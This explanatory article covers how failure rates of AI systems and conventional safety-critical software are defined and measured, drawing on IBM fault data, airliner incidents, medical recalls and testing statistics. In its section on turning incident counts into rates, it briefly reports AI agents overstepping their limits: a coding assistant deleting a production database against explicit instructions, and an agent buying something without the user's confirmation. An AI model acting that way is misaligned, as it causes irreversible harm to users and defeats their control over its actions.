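# How often deployed learned systems fail, and how failure rates are measured

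## What counts as a failure in a system that learned its behaviour?

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include the software that spots pedestrians for a driverless car, the models that flag suspicious shadows on X-rays, the language models behind chatbots, and the coding agents that edit files and run commands for programmers. All of them sometimes fail. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a system, insure it or license it wants to know how often, and engineers try to answer with a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the exposure, the amount of use over which those failures were counted.

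Both parts of that fraction are hard to determine, because someone has to define what counts as a failure and measure how much the system is used. Engineers developed a vocabulary for this over several decades, mostly for conventional software, whose behaviour programmers write explicitly, usually to meet a written specification. Most of that vocabulary also applies to learned systems, but some of it fits badly because of how training works.

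### How training fixes behaviour

The usual kind of learned system today is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out more or less random. A training program feeds in an example, such as a photograph that a person has labelled "pedestrian", compares the network's output with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the output less wrong. It repeats this with one example after another. For a language model, the examples are mostly stretches of text in which the model has to predict what comes next, and later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. When the developer stops training and freezes the weights, they determine how the system responds. Language models "aren't programmed directly by humans", as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts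 it, and the strategies they learn in training are inscrutable even to their developers.

The specification for a conventional shutdown program in a chemical plant might contain a clause such as "if the pressure exceeds 40 bar, open the relief valve within half a second". A reviewer can find the lines of code that carry out that clause and check them against it before the plant starts. Nobody can do this for a pedestrian detector. It is required to detect pedestrians, but no one can write down what every pedestrian looks like in every light, which is why the developers turned to training. Even a complete description would have no matching line among the weights. Reviewers therefore have to run the system on inputs and see whether the outputs meet the requirement.

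Developers of language models do write requirements down. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) as an attempt "to make intended model behavior explicit", and a reader can check a given answer against it. The document guides training, but OpenAI acknowledges in it that its production models do not yet fully match it, so the company runs evaluations to measure how closely they do. In one of these, OpenAI put overall compliance for its later GPT-5 models in the mid-to-high 80s. That score depends on the prompts in the evaluation, so it cannot be used to work out how many ordinary conversations go wrong.

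### Faults, failures and oracles

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, and a fault is the defect that causes it. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, so the number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often the program fails. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a classic study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2.

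The term "fault" fits learned systems badly. *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) calls these systems "inherently faulty not by design, but by paradigm". A model fitted statistically to data will be wrong on some share of inputs even if nobody made a mistake in building it, so there may be no defective line of code to find and no patch that removes only that defect. Its failures can still be counted in the same way as those of other systems.

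Counting failures requires a standard, and the written specification may not be the right one. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what the system is for. A system can follow its specification and still do something its users find unacceptable, in which case the specification was itself at fault. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". Lyu, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1996 handbook on software reliability, gives the user's judgement more weight and says a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. That definition works for a crashed telephone exchange but much less well for a chatbot whose wrong answer sounds right, because a user who believes the answer won't notice a problem.

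Every failure count depends on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether a given output was a failure. The oracle can be a rule (did the code pass its tests?), a person, or another language model, which is called a grader in that role. Oracles are sometimes wrong, and changing the oracle can change the measured rate even if the system hasn't changed. Some cases are also a matter of choice. If a support chatbot declines to answer and passes the customer to a human, one firm may regard that as good service and another as a failure. Zhao insists that an assessment settle such cases in advance. Studies of language models and agents often count "misbehaviour", but each study defines it differently, so a misbehaviour rate means little without its definition.

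Failures also differ in severity. Avižienis and colleagues rank them from minor, where the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, where it is orders of magnitude larger. A reliable system can still be unsafe if its rare failures do catastrophic harm, as *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out, and an unreliable system can be safe if its frequent failures are always harmless. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how serious the breaches are. It also leaves both scores out of its overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still get a good average.

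### One model, two failure rates

How often a system fails depends on what people ask of it. The operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use, together with their frequencies. With a profile and an oracle in hand, one can write down the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails the next time someone calls on it:

**PFD = Σ P(x) · F(x), summed over all possible inputs x**

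Here P(x) is the frequency of input x in the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on that input and 0 if it does not. The formula adds up the frequencies of all the inputs on which the system fails. The international safety standard IEC 61508 uses the term only for dangerous failures of a safety function, but the same sum works for any failure that the oracle can recognise. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses it for image classifiers, with misclassification as the failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) applies it to learned models in general and treats every incorrect response as a failure. Many language models pick their words partly at random, so they can succeed on an input once and fail on it the next time. For these models, F(x) is the probability of failure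 on input x, and the rest of the formula is unchanged.

Nobody can list all possible inputs to a chatbot, but we can group them. Suppose a support chatbot fails on 1% of simple requests, such as opening hours and password resets, and on 20% of billing disputes. An online shop and a telephone company both buy it. Simple requests make up 95% of the shop's conversations and 60% of the telephone company's, and the rest are billing disputes.

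| | Simple requests | Billing disputes | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 0.95 × 1% = 0.95% | 0.05 × 20% = 1.00% | 1.95% |
| Telephone company | 0.60 × 1% = 0.60% | 0.40 × 20% = 8.00% | 8.60% |

The two firms use identical weights, but the telephone company's failure rate is more than four times the shop's. Over 100,000 conversations, the shop should expect about 1,950 failures and the telephone company about 8,600. Their repair priorities would also differ, because halving the failure rate on simple requests would help the shop almost as much as halving it on disputes, while disputes cause nearly all of the telephone company's failures. A test suite with equal numbers of simple requests and disputes would give a failure rate of 10.5%, which is higher than either firm's. Such a difference between the inputs in testing or training and the inputs in use is called distribution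 shift.

As Zhao's title indicates, a language model's reliability is a property of the model and a particular population of users together, because users differ in what they request and what they consider acceptable. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that changing only the assumed mix of the two substantially changed the reliability they inferred for the model. They chose those mixes for illustration and did not take them from real users. Measuring a real mix is harder because records of use are private and incomplete, and people's habits change.

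Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without failure. If each task starts afresh and the outcomes are independent, that probability is (1 − PFD) raised to the power of the number of tasks. This gives about an 82% chance of ten conversations in a row without a failure at the shop, and about a 41% chance at the telephone company.

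### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People often call learned systems unpredictable, and the word covers at least three complaints. The system may be wrong by a stated standard. It may behave differently when someone repeats or rewords the same request. Or it may do something its developers did not foresee. (Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" for something else again, namely whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.)

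A system's failure rate does not show how consistent it is. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and always fails the other half succeeds 50% of the time, and so does an agent with an even chance on every task. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by taking the success rate p on each task and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 on this measure and the second scores 0. A user can avoid the first agent's failures by not giving it the tasks it fails, but the second agent's failures follow no pattern that the user could learn.

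Real agents lie in between, and the inconsistency is large. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in a set of ordinary desktop jobs. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so the outcome varied from run to run on roughly two tasks in five. Random word choice explains only part of this. With that randomness switched off, the three smaller models they tested still had a lower rate of succeeding in all three of three runs than their average success rate, and the two rates would be equal if every run of a task had the same outcome. Some of the inconsistency also came from unclear instructions, which left the agent to guess what counted as success. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell this out, the share that the GPT-5 agent solved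 in all three of three runs rose from 45% to 58%.

Rewording has similar effects. Zhao cites an experiment on a small older model, LLaMA-2-13B, in which changing the prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 with paraphrased instructions. They found that sensitivity to wording still varied considerably between models, though the latest ones had improved slightly.

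Whether a failure was unforeseen depends on what the developers had imagined. Avižienis and colleagues allow for failures that people recognise only from their consequences, because the specification never covered the case. Such failures are less common than they appear from the headlines. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of the software company Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Somebody had foreseen that kind of failure and prohibited it, but nobody could tell when it would happen.

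Most field data count outputs that are wrong by a stated standard, such as crashes, misread scans and broken rules. This is partly for convenience, since an observer needs only the output and the standard. Measuring inconsistency requires running the same request again, which seldom happens in a controlled way in everyday use, and measuring surprise requires a record of what the developers expected beforehand. A system that is often wrong can still have a predictable overall failure rate. As long as its mix of customers holds steady, the online shop can budget quite confidently for its 1,950 failures without knowing which conversations will fail.

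### From counts to rates

The Replit deletion is one of three incidents that Rabanser and colleagues list. In the others, an OpenAI agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. These incidents show that such failures can happen but not how often, because a list of incidents doesn't include the number of tasks performed. The same three events could come from a thousand tasks or a billion. Trends in incident counts mislead for the same reason. If reported incidents triple in a year while use grows tenfold, and people report them as diligently as before, the failure rate has fallen by 70%. In a typical test record that Lyu prints, the running total of failures climbs from 4 to 24 over 72 hours, while the rate falls from one failure every two hours to one every eight.

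The natural unit of exposure depends on the system. Failures are counted per demand for systems that act only when called on, such as a reactor's protection system or an image classifier, and per hour or per mile for systems that run continuously. Zhao warns that these metrics are not interchangeable. Converting one into another requires knowing how people use the system. For example, a car that has one incident every 10,000 miles has one every 667 hours if it averages 15 miles an hour in a city, but one every 167 hours if it averages 60 on a motorway.

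Failure rates are harder to convert between units for language models, because a task can take one turn of conversation or hundreds. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its turns will fail about 5% of five-turn tasks and nearly 40% of fifty-turn tasks, provided the mistakes are independent and the agent never recovers from one. Real agents sometimes recover, and their mistakes tend to cluster, so this conversion is only a rough guide. Crashes per million miles and wrong answers per thousand questions also count failures of different severity, so converting the units would not make the two rates comparable.

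## How often does conventional critical software fail in use?

Companies and accident investigators have recorded field failures of conventional software since at least the 1970s, but the quality of the accompanying usage data varies a lot. Airlines log flying hours, so an investigator can turn a count of in-flight failures into a rate. Counts of recalled medical devices often come without any figure for how much people used them.

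### Nine IBM products

Edward Adams did the IBM study that Zhao cites and published it in 1984. According to Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), Adams analysed the design errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. The nine products he studied included the MVS operating system and the IMS database. For each fault, he estimated how long, on average, a customer would run the product before that fault caused a failure. Cobb and Mills (1990) reprint his results in eight classes in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*. The table below gives the averages for the nine products, with a third column calculated from the first two.

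| Average time to a failure | Share of faults | Failures a year from these faults, in a product with 100 faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 0.018 | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 0.037 | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 0.067 | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 0.104 | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 0.158 | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 0.200 | 23.7% |
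| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 0.253 | 30.0% |

A single five-year fault causes as many failures as a thousand faults from the top row. The third column adds up to 0.84 failures a year, so a customer running a product with 100 typical faults would see a failure about every 14 months. Removing all 33 of the rarest faults would lengthen the average wait between failures by three or four days, while removing only the one five-year fault would lengthen it to nearly 19 months.

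The rarest class made up between 31% and 34% of the faults in each of the nine products, even though products such as an operating system and a database have little in common. IBM could observe a fault that appears once in 5,000 years because it had many customers. Across 10,000 installations, such a fault would cause about two failures a year. The data don't include faults that no customer had yet run into, so the true share of very rare faults was probably higher.

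Adams wanted to know whether customers should install every fix in advance or wait until a fault affected them. He concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes early came from fixing a small number of frequent faults, which customers found soon after release. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams also found that most failures were caused by faults introduced while trying to fix other failures.

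These figures make the usual measure of software quality, the number of faults per thousand lines of code, look rather uninformative. Ladkin and three colleagues agreed in 2004 that good practice left less than one fault per thousand lines in delivered software. The British firm Praxis did far better on a smart-card system of 100,000 lines, with 0.04 per thousand, or about four faults in all. If those four were typical of IBM's, the system would fail about once in 30 years. If one of them happened to be a five-year fault, it would fail at least six times as often, with exactly the same fault count. (Nobody has shown that Adams's distribution holds for software built as carefully as this, so the 30 years is only an illustration.)

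Some products have no reported software failures. Cobb and Mills give the example of IBM's Wheelwriter, an electronic typewriter with 63,000 lines of software, which had millions of users and had been on the market for more than six years. Cobb and Mills were promoting the development methods behind it, and some failures may have gone unreported because a typist who got an odd result could simply press the key again. Even so, with that many users, a common fault would have been hard to miss.

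### Aviation's clean record and its exclusions

IBM's products were commercial software, and most of their failures wasted people's time. Airliner software must meet much stricter standards. The main ones have been DO-178B, published in 1992, and its 2011 successor, DO-178C, which changed little of the core text. Both set objectives for how developers plan, review and test software, with more demanding objectives where a failure could have worse consequences.

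Daniels and Tudor write in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) that in nearly 30 years nobody has ascribed a hull loss in passenger service to DO-178B software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. (A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or leaves it beyond economic repair.) In support they cite a 2011 conference paper by Daniels himself, which is older than the claim. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, independently reached a similar view. Its *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) reports that people in the industry hold the certification process in high regard, and that software had been implicated in only a handful of incidents.

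A count of zero needs an exposure figure like any other count. Daniels and Tudor, who reject the usual statistical models of software failure, give the size of the world's commercial jet fleet (27,012 aircraft) but not its flying hours. If each jet flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would log about 81 million hours annually. Some of those jets carry software that predates the standard, so the exposure behind the claim is smaller than the fleet's total, but it must still be very large.

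The claim's qualifications also make it narrow. Because it counts only hull losses, it leaves out flights that ended safely after a software fault. The National Research Council describes two from 2005. On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London, one engine lost power and another began to fluctuate after a fuel-control computer failed. A working backup was available, but faulty software logic left the failed computer in control. On a Boeing 777 out of Perth, the instruments indicated that the aircraft was both flying too fast and about to stall. A motion sensor had failed some time before, and the unit that relied on it had recorded the failure. Because of a software flaw, the unit didn't recheck the sensor after the power was switched off and on, and the aircraft climbed 2,000 feet while the pilot was trying to descend. Both crews landed safely.

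The claim also doesn't cover failures on the ground. In September 2004, a countdown timer in air traffic control software at a centre in Palmdale, California, reached zero and shut the system down, and controllers lost voice contact with the aircraft in their area. The backup failed within a minute. At least five times, aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. The US Federal Aviation Administration already knew about the bug and had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days until a patch arrived, but the staff hadn't done so.

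### Software that did what its requirements said

The most important exclusion is software that correctly implements unsafe requirements. Daniels and Tudor list four accidents involving such software and regard requirements as the weak point in avionics software.

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway in Warsaw. Ground spoilers and reverse thrust help slow an aircraft after touchdown but would be dangerous to deploy in the air, so the requirements allowed them only once both main landing-gear legs registered weight on the wheels. That condition was met late, which delayed the braking.

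Another A320 overran the runway in São Paulo on 17 July 2007. The crew knew that one of its two thrust reversers was out of order, and the pilot pulled only the other engine's lever into reverse. The requirements allowed a reverser to deploy only if both levers were at idle or in reverse.

The other two accidents are the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019. An automatic system called MCAS could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The requirements did not adequately address a faulty sensor, and when one failed, the software followed its specification and trimmed the aircraft fully nose-down.

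Similar accidents happen outside aviation. The National Research Council describes a US soldier in Afghanistan who entered the coordinates for an air strike on a handheld satellite receiver, then noticed a low-battery warning and changed the battery before sending them. The designers had made the receiver reset its coordinates to its own position after a battery change, so the soldier sent his own position. Three soldiers reportedly died.

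Whether these count as software failures depends on the definition. A programmer who compares the code with its specification would find nothing wrong, but Avižienis and colleagues would count all of them, because their definitions include faults in the specification. The four airline accidents therefore add either zero or four to the total. Daniels and Tudor's zero is good evidence that the industry can turn requirements into code with very few dangerous mistakes, but much weaker evidence that software rarely contributes to accidents.

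Attribution would be difficult even with an agreed definition, because accidents usually have several causes. At São Paulo, the broken reverser, the pilot's handling of the levers and the software requirement all contributed. One investigator could reasonably classify that accident as crew error and another as a software failure, so their statistics would differ even if they agreed on every fact.

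### Qantas flight 72

One incident has unusually good exposure figures. On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth, with 303 passengers and 12 crew. It carried three air data inertial reference units, which supply the other computers with airspeed, altitude and similar measurements. One of them began sending intermittent wrong values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the pilots started getting stall and overspeed warnings that did not match the other instruments.

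Two minutes after the first spikes, the aircraft suddenly pitched down to 8.4 degrees below level. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. The pitch-down threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, and at least 60 passengers had their seat belts undone. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

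The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) spent three years on the investigation. Its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), attributes the accident to a malfunction in the reference unit combined with a design weakness in the flight control software.

The malfunction was probably a hardware problem. The unit's processor sometimes attached the label of one measurement to the value of another and sent the result out as valid data. The investigators thought a rare event had probably triggered this in a slightly susceptible component. They found a software bug, electromagnetic interference and several other triggers unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere could have struck a chip, but there wasn't enough evidence to tell. When the crew of an affected aircraft switched such a unit off and on again, it worked normally.

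The design weakness was in how the flight control computers handled the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The software normally averaged the readings from two of the three units. If one of those two differed sharply from the others, the software ignored the new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. It then accepted the next readings without checking them in the same way. This filtered out nearly all the spikes on the flight, but a second spike exactly 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. The software averaged one such spike, of 50.6 degrees, with a normal reading and got an angle of attack of 26 degrees, so the computers commanded the elevators to push the nose down.

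No component in the flight control computers broke. They carried out the algorithm that Airbus had designed in 1991 and 1992, and would have done the same on any A330 that received those inputs. As with many of the IBM faults, the weakness came from a fix. Airbus had found a problem with an earlier version of the algorithm in flight tests, and its replacement introduced the weakness. Reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment all missed it, largely because nobody had seen a reference unit fail in this way and so nobody had thought to test for it. The ATSB accepts that the requirements were incomplete, but adds that engineers would realistically have written a requirement about repeated spikes only if they had already known about the problem.

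The ATSB gives a count and an exposure for both the malfunction and the pitch-down, and its maintenance data are enough to calculate a third rate for the Qantas fleet alone.

| Event | Count | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-spike malfunction, all units of this model | 3 | over 128 million unit hours | under 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per unit hour (one in 43 million hours) |
| Resulting pitch-down, all A330s and A340s | 1 | over 28 million flight hours | under 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour (one in 28 million hours) |
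| Data-spike malfunction, Qantas A330s, 2003–2008 | 3 | 312,834 flight hours | 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour (one in about 104,000 hours) |

The first two rates are in different units because each aircraft carries three reference units, which run for longer than the flight. The certification guidance classed an event of this severity as "hazardous" and allowed a probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The pitch-down rate falls within that range, so the A330's performance was acceptable under that guidance even with the fault.

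That result is uncertain, because a single event gives only a rough estimate of a rate. The usual 95% interval for one event in 28 million hours runs from about 1 × 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the upper end is outside the permitted range. The result also depends on the event's severity class. The investigators argued that a similar upset was very unlikely to destroy an aircraft, partly because the software's nose-down corrections were weaker or inactive near the ground. If they had classed the event as catastrophic, the usual target of one failure in a billion hours would have applied, and the observed rate would have been about 36 times that target.

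The third row of the table makes it even harder to settle on a single failure rate. All three malfunctions happened on Qantas aircraft, and two involved the same unit, in the same aircraft, two years apart. Per unit hour, the rate on the Qantas fleet was roughly a hundred times the worldwide average. Some of that difference arises because the fleet was singled out after the malfunctions happened, and the investigators found nothing in the airline's maintenance or operating practices to explain it. They thought only a small number of units were susceptible. If so, the worldwide figure averages a few units that have a fairly high failure rate with many that have a rate close to zero, and it describes neither group well.

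Other airlines may also have had similar malfunctions that the manufacturer never learned of, because it heard about a problem only if the airline sent the unit back. The ATSB's account of "dozing", a different fault in which a unit stopped sending data, shows how many cases could be missed this way. The manufacturer found about 100 cases a year in 2008 and 2009 by reading the memories of units returned for any reason. The true number was probably much higher, because normal flying overwrote the evidence within about a week and Airbus advised airlines to leave a unit in place if it passed its tests on the ground. Airbus told the investigators that it couldn't give a rate for undetected failures, because that depended on what operators noticed and reported.

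In 2008 the average unit had a confirmed failure about every 19,600 hours, making ordinary failures some 2,000 times as frequent as the known spike malfunctions. Airlines can tolerate ordinary failures because the unit usually flags its own fault and two others are still working. In the spike malfunction, the unit kept labelling its wrong air data as valid, so protection depended on an algorithm that did not cover every case.

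### Medical device recalls

The failure record for medical devices is larger than aviation's but much less precise. According to the National Research Council, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) studied 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them, or 7.7%, to faulty software. In 192 of the 242, or almost 80%, programmers had introduced the defect during maintenance, while changing an existing product. This fits both Adams's finding about fixes and the history of the Airbus algorithm. Reliability evidence for one version of a program may therefore be a poor guide to the next version, even if the change was meant to be an improvement.

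The 7.7% is a share of recalls and can't be turned into a failure rate. A manufacturer may recall a device before it has harmed anyone, or only after years of failures, and a recall can cover a dozen devices or tens of thousands. Software makes large recalls more likely, because every copy of a program contains the same fault. Between 1990 and 2000, recalls for problems in built-in software affected more than 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, 41% of all recalled devices of this type. This percentage is much higher than 7.7% partly because it counts devices instead of recalls, and partly because these implants depend heavily on software. Calculating a failure rate from either figure would require knowing how many devices were in use, for how long, and how many of them failed. Recalls of AI-based devices have the same limitation.

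Underreporting is an even bigger problem. The National Research Council cites a 1986 survey by the US General Accounting Office of more than 1,000 device failures, of which hospitals and manufacturers had reported only 1% to the FDA. About 9% of the failures had caused an injury, so even if every report concerned an injury, about eight injuries in nine went unreported. Multiplying later counts by 100 would not correct for this, because the survey is older than the recall study and covered devices of all kinds. The chance that someone reports a failure also surely depends on how bad it was and whether anyone recognised the device as the cause.

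The FDA's database of device problems has the opposite weakness, since it contains many reports with no clear link to software. It lists almost 30,000 deaths and almost 600,000 injuries from device failures between 1985 and 2005, but hardware caused some of these failures. Some serious software failures don't involve a medical device. At a hospital in the Chicago area, a fault in the pharmacy database made every patient's medication record inaccessible for almost a day. Staff collected paper records from the nurses' stations and typed everything in again. No patient was harmed, and a count of device recalls would not include the incident.

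### Digital systems in nuclear plants

Digital control and protection systems in nuclear plants are hard to assess, even though regulators watch the plants closely. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, give several reasons, including limited operating experience and inconsistent classification of failures across the industry. Experience is limited partly because a protection system that shuts a reactor down in an emergency may go a long time without a real demand, so years of operation can add very little evidence of how it performs when needed. Inconsistent classification makes this small record harder to use. If one plant logs a frozen controller as a hardware fault and another logs the same event as a software fault, combining their logs will give the wrong rate for both types of fault.

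Idaho National Laboratory, where Liu and Ma work, has been studying the operating data on behalf of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to the lab's slides, the project's aims include estimating the reliability of digital equipment "including software", as far as the data allow, and estimating how often several pieces of equipment fail together from the same cause.

Such common-cause failures matter because nuclear safety relies on redundancy. Suppose a plant has two shutdown channels, and each fails on one demand in 1,000 because of random hardware faults. If the faults are independent, both channels will fail together on one demand in a million. Now suppose both channels run the same program, which has a fault that shows up on one demand in 10,000. That fault disables both channels at once, so the chance of losing them together is about 100 times higher than it would be from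 hardware faults alone. In a report for the Electric Power Research Institute, Nguyen and Torok call such failures an unsettled technical and regulatory issue, both for new plants and for old ones replacing analogue equipment.

One possible remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested this idea. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Les Hatton later calculated from the same data that a majority vote among three versions would still be, on average, five to nine times as reliable as a single version, though this is a far smaller gain than independent failures would have given. Using separate teams would not have helped the aircraft at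 Warsaw or São Paulo, because teams that start from the same wrong requirement will all implement it.

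## How much operation does it take to show that a failure rate is low?

Airliner software has a record built up over decades of flying. A regulator licensing a new system can't wait that long, and often has little more than test results. The best possible test result is a long run with no failures, and a short calculation gives the failure rates that such a run can rule out.

### What a clean run proves

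Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability p, and the outcome of one demand has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does get through them, p could still be almost anything, but large values would make the clean run a remarkable piece of luck. An assessor who refuses to believe in luck of less than one chance in 20 can find the largest p still worth worrying about by solving

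**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound on p at 95% confidence is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the bound is about 4.6/n.

A support chatbot that handles 3,000 conversations without a failure has shown, at 95% confidence, that it fails at most once in 1,000. Showing that it fails at most once in a million would take three million conversations without a failure. The same arithmetic works for systems that run continuously, with hours in place of conversations. If the test covers n conversations or hours, one failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and ten failures raise it to about 17/n.

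The IEC 61508 standard applies this arithmetic to software with an operating history. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest, and its Annex D lists how much failure-free operation each level requires.

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands, 95% | Clean demands, 99% | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours, 95% | Clean hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
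| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3 × 10³ | 4.6 × 10³ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 3 × 10² | 4.6 × 10² | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |

The copy of this table in Daniels and Tudor has 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. The formula gives 4.6 × 10⁶, as shown here. The smaller figure can't be right because 99% confidence would then require fewer hours than 95%.

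The annex bases its requirements on the lowest failure rate in each band. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, use the highest, so they require a tenth as much evidence. For SIL 4 in continuous use, they require 460 million hours at 99% confidence, compared with 4.6 billion in the annex. Both figures follow from the formula, but the smaller one is only enough to show that a system's failure rate is no higher than the band's upper limit.

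For systems that act on demand, such tests are sometimes feasible. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was tested on 46,000 demands, the number it would have to handle without failure to give 99% confidence in a rate of no more than one failure per 10,000 demands. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that this testing took place after the software was licensed. The tests available at licensing were not statistically representative of real demands. Experts who weighed them alongside other evidence were willing to accept a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the one in 10,000 originally required. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety case found that one in 1,000 was enough.

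### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation sets a far stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for each critical system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in any given critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems.

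In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how much testing it would take to show rates this low. Their example system had a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission, which implies an average of 10 ÷ 10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰, hours between failures. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. With ten copies, as many as most test budgets allow, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would be 114 years. Even then, one failure is very little to base a rate on. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low would take a failure-free run three times as long, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

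Developers fix bugs as they find them, so the failure rate falls. Reliability growth models fit a curve to this decline and extend it, which seems to let developers predict a very low rate from a modest amount of testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure on each input was 0.107 after programmers had removed two bugs and 0.00077 after they had removed six. On the fitted curve, each further fix cuts the rate to about a quarter of its previous value. A flight controller that processes ten inputs a second would need a rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and the curve reaches that rate after 23 fixes.

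The programmers still have to find the 23rd bug, which on the same curve causes a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, it would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Growth models can't save much time because the last bug is almost as rare as the failures the requirement permits. These estimates also assume that the curve keeps its shape for 11 orders of magnitude beyond the data, which nobody could check.

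In practice, progress slows long before that. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. The testers had run the system nearly 12 times as long for less than a fourfold improvement. We would expect this from Adams's IBM data, since the faults that cause failures most often show up first.

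Fixes can also introduce new faults, and there is no limit to how bad a new fault might be. For safety-critical software, Littlewood conservatively advises treating the program as new after each fix and counting only the failure-free operation since then. A team that finds a bug after 40,000 clean demands in a 46,000-demand test would have to fix it and restart the count from zero.

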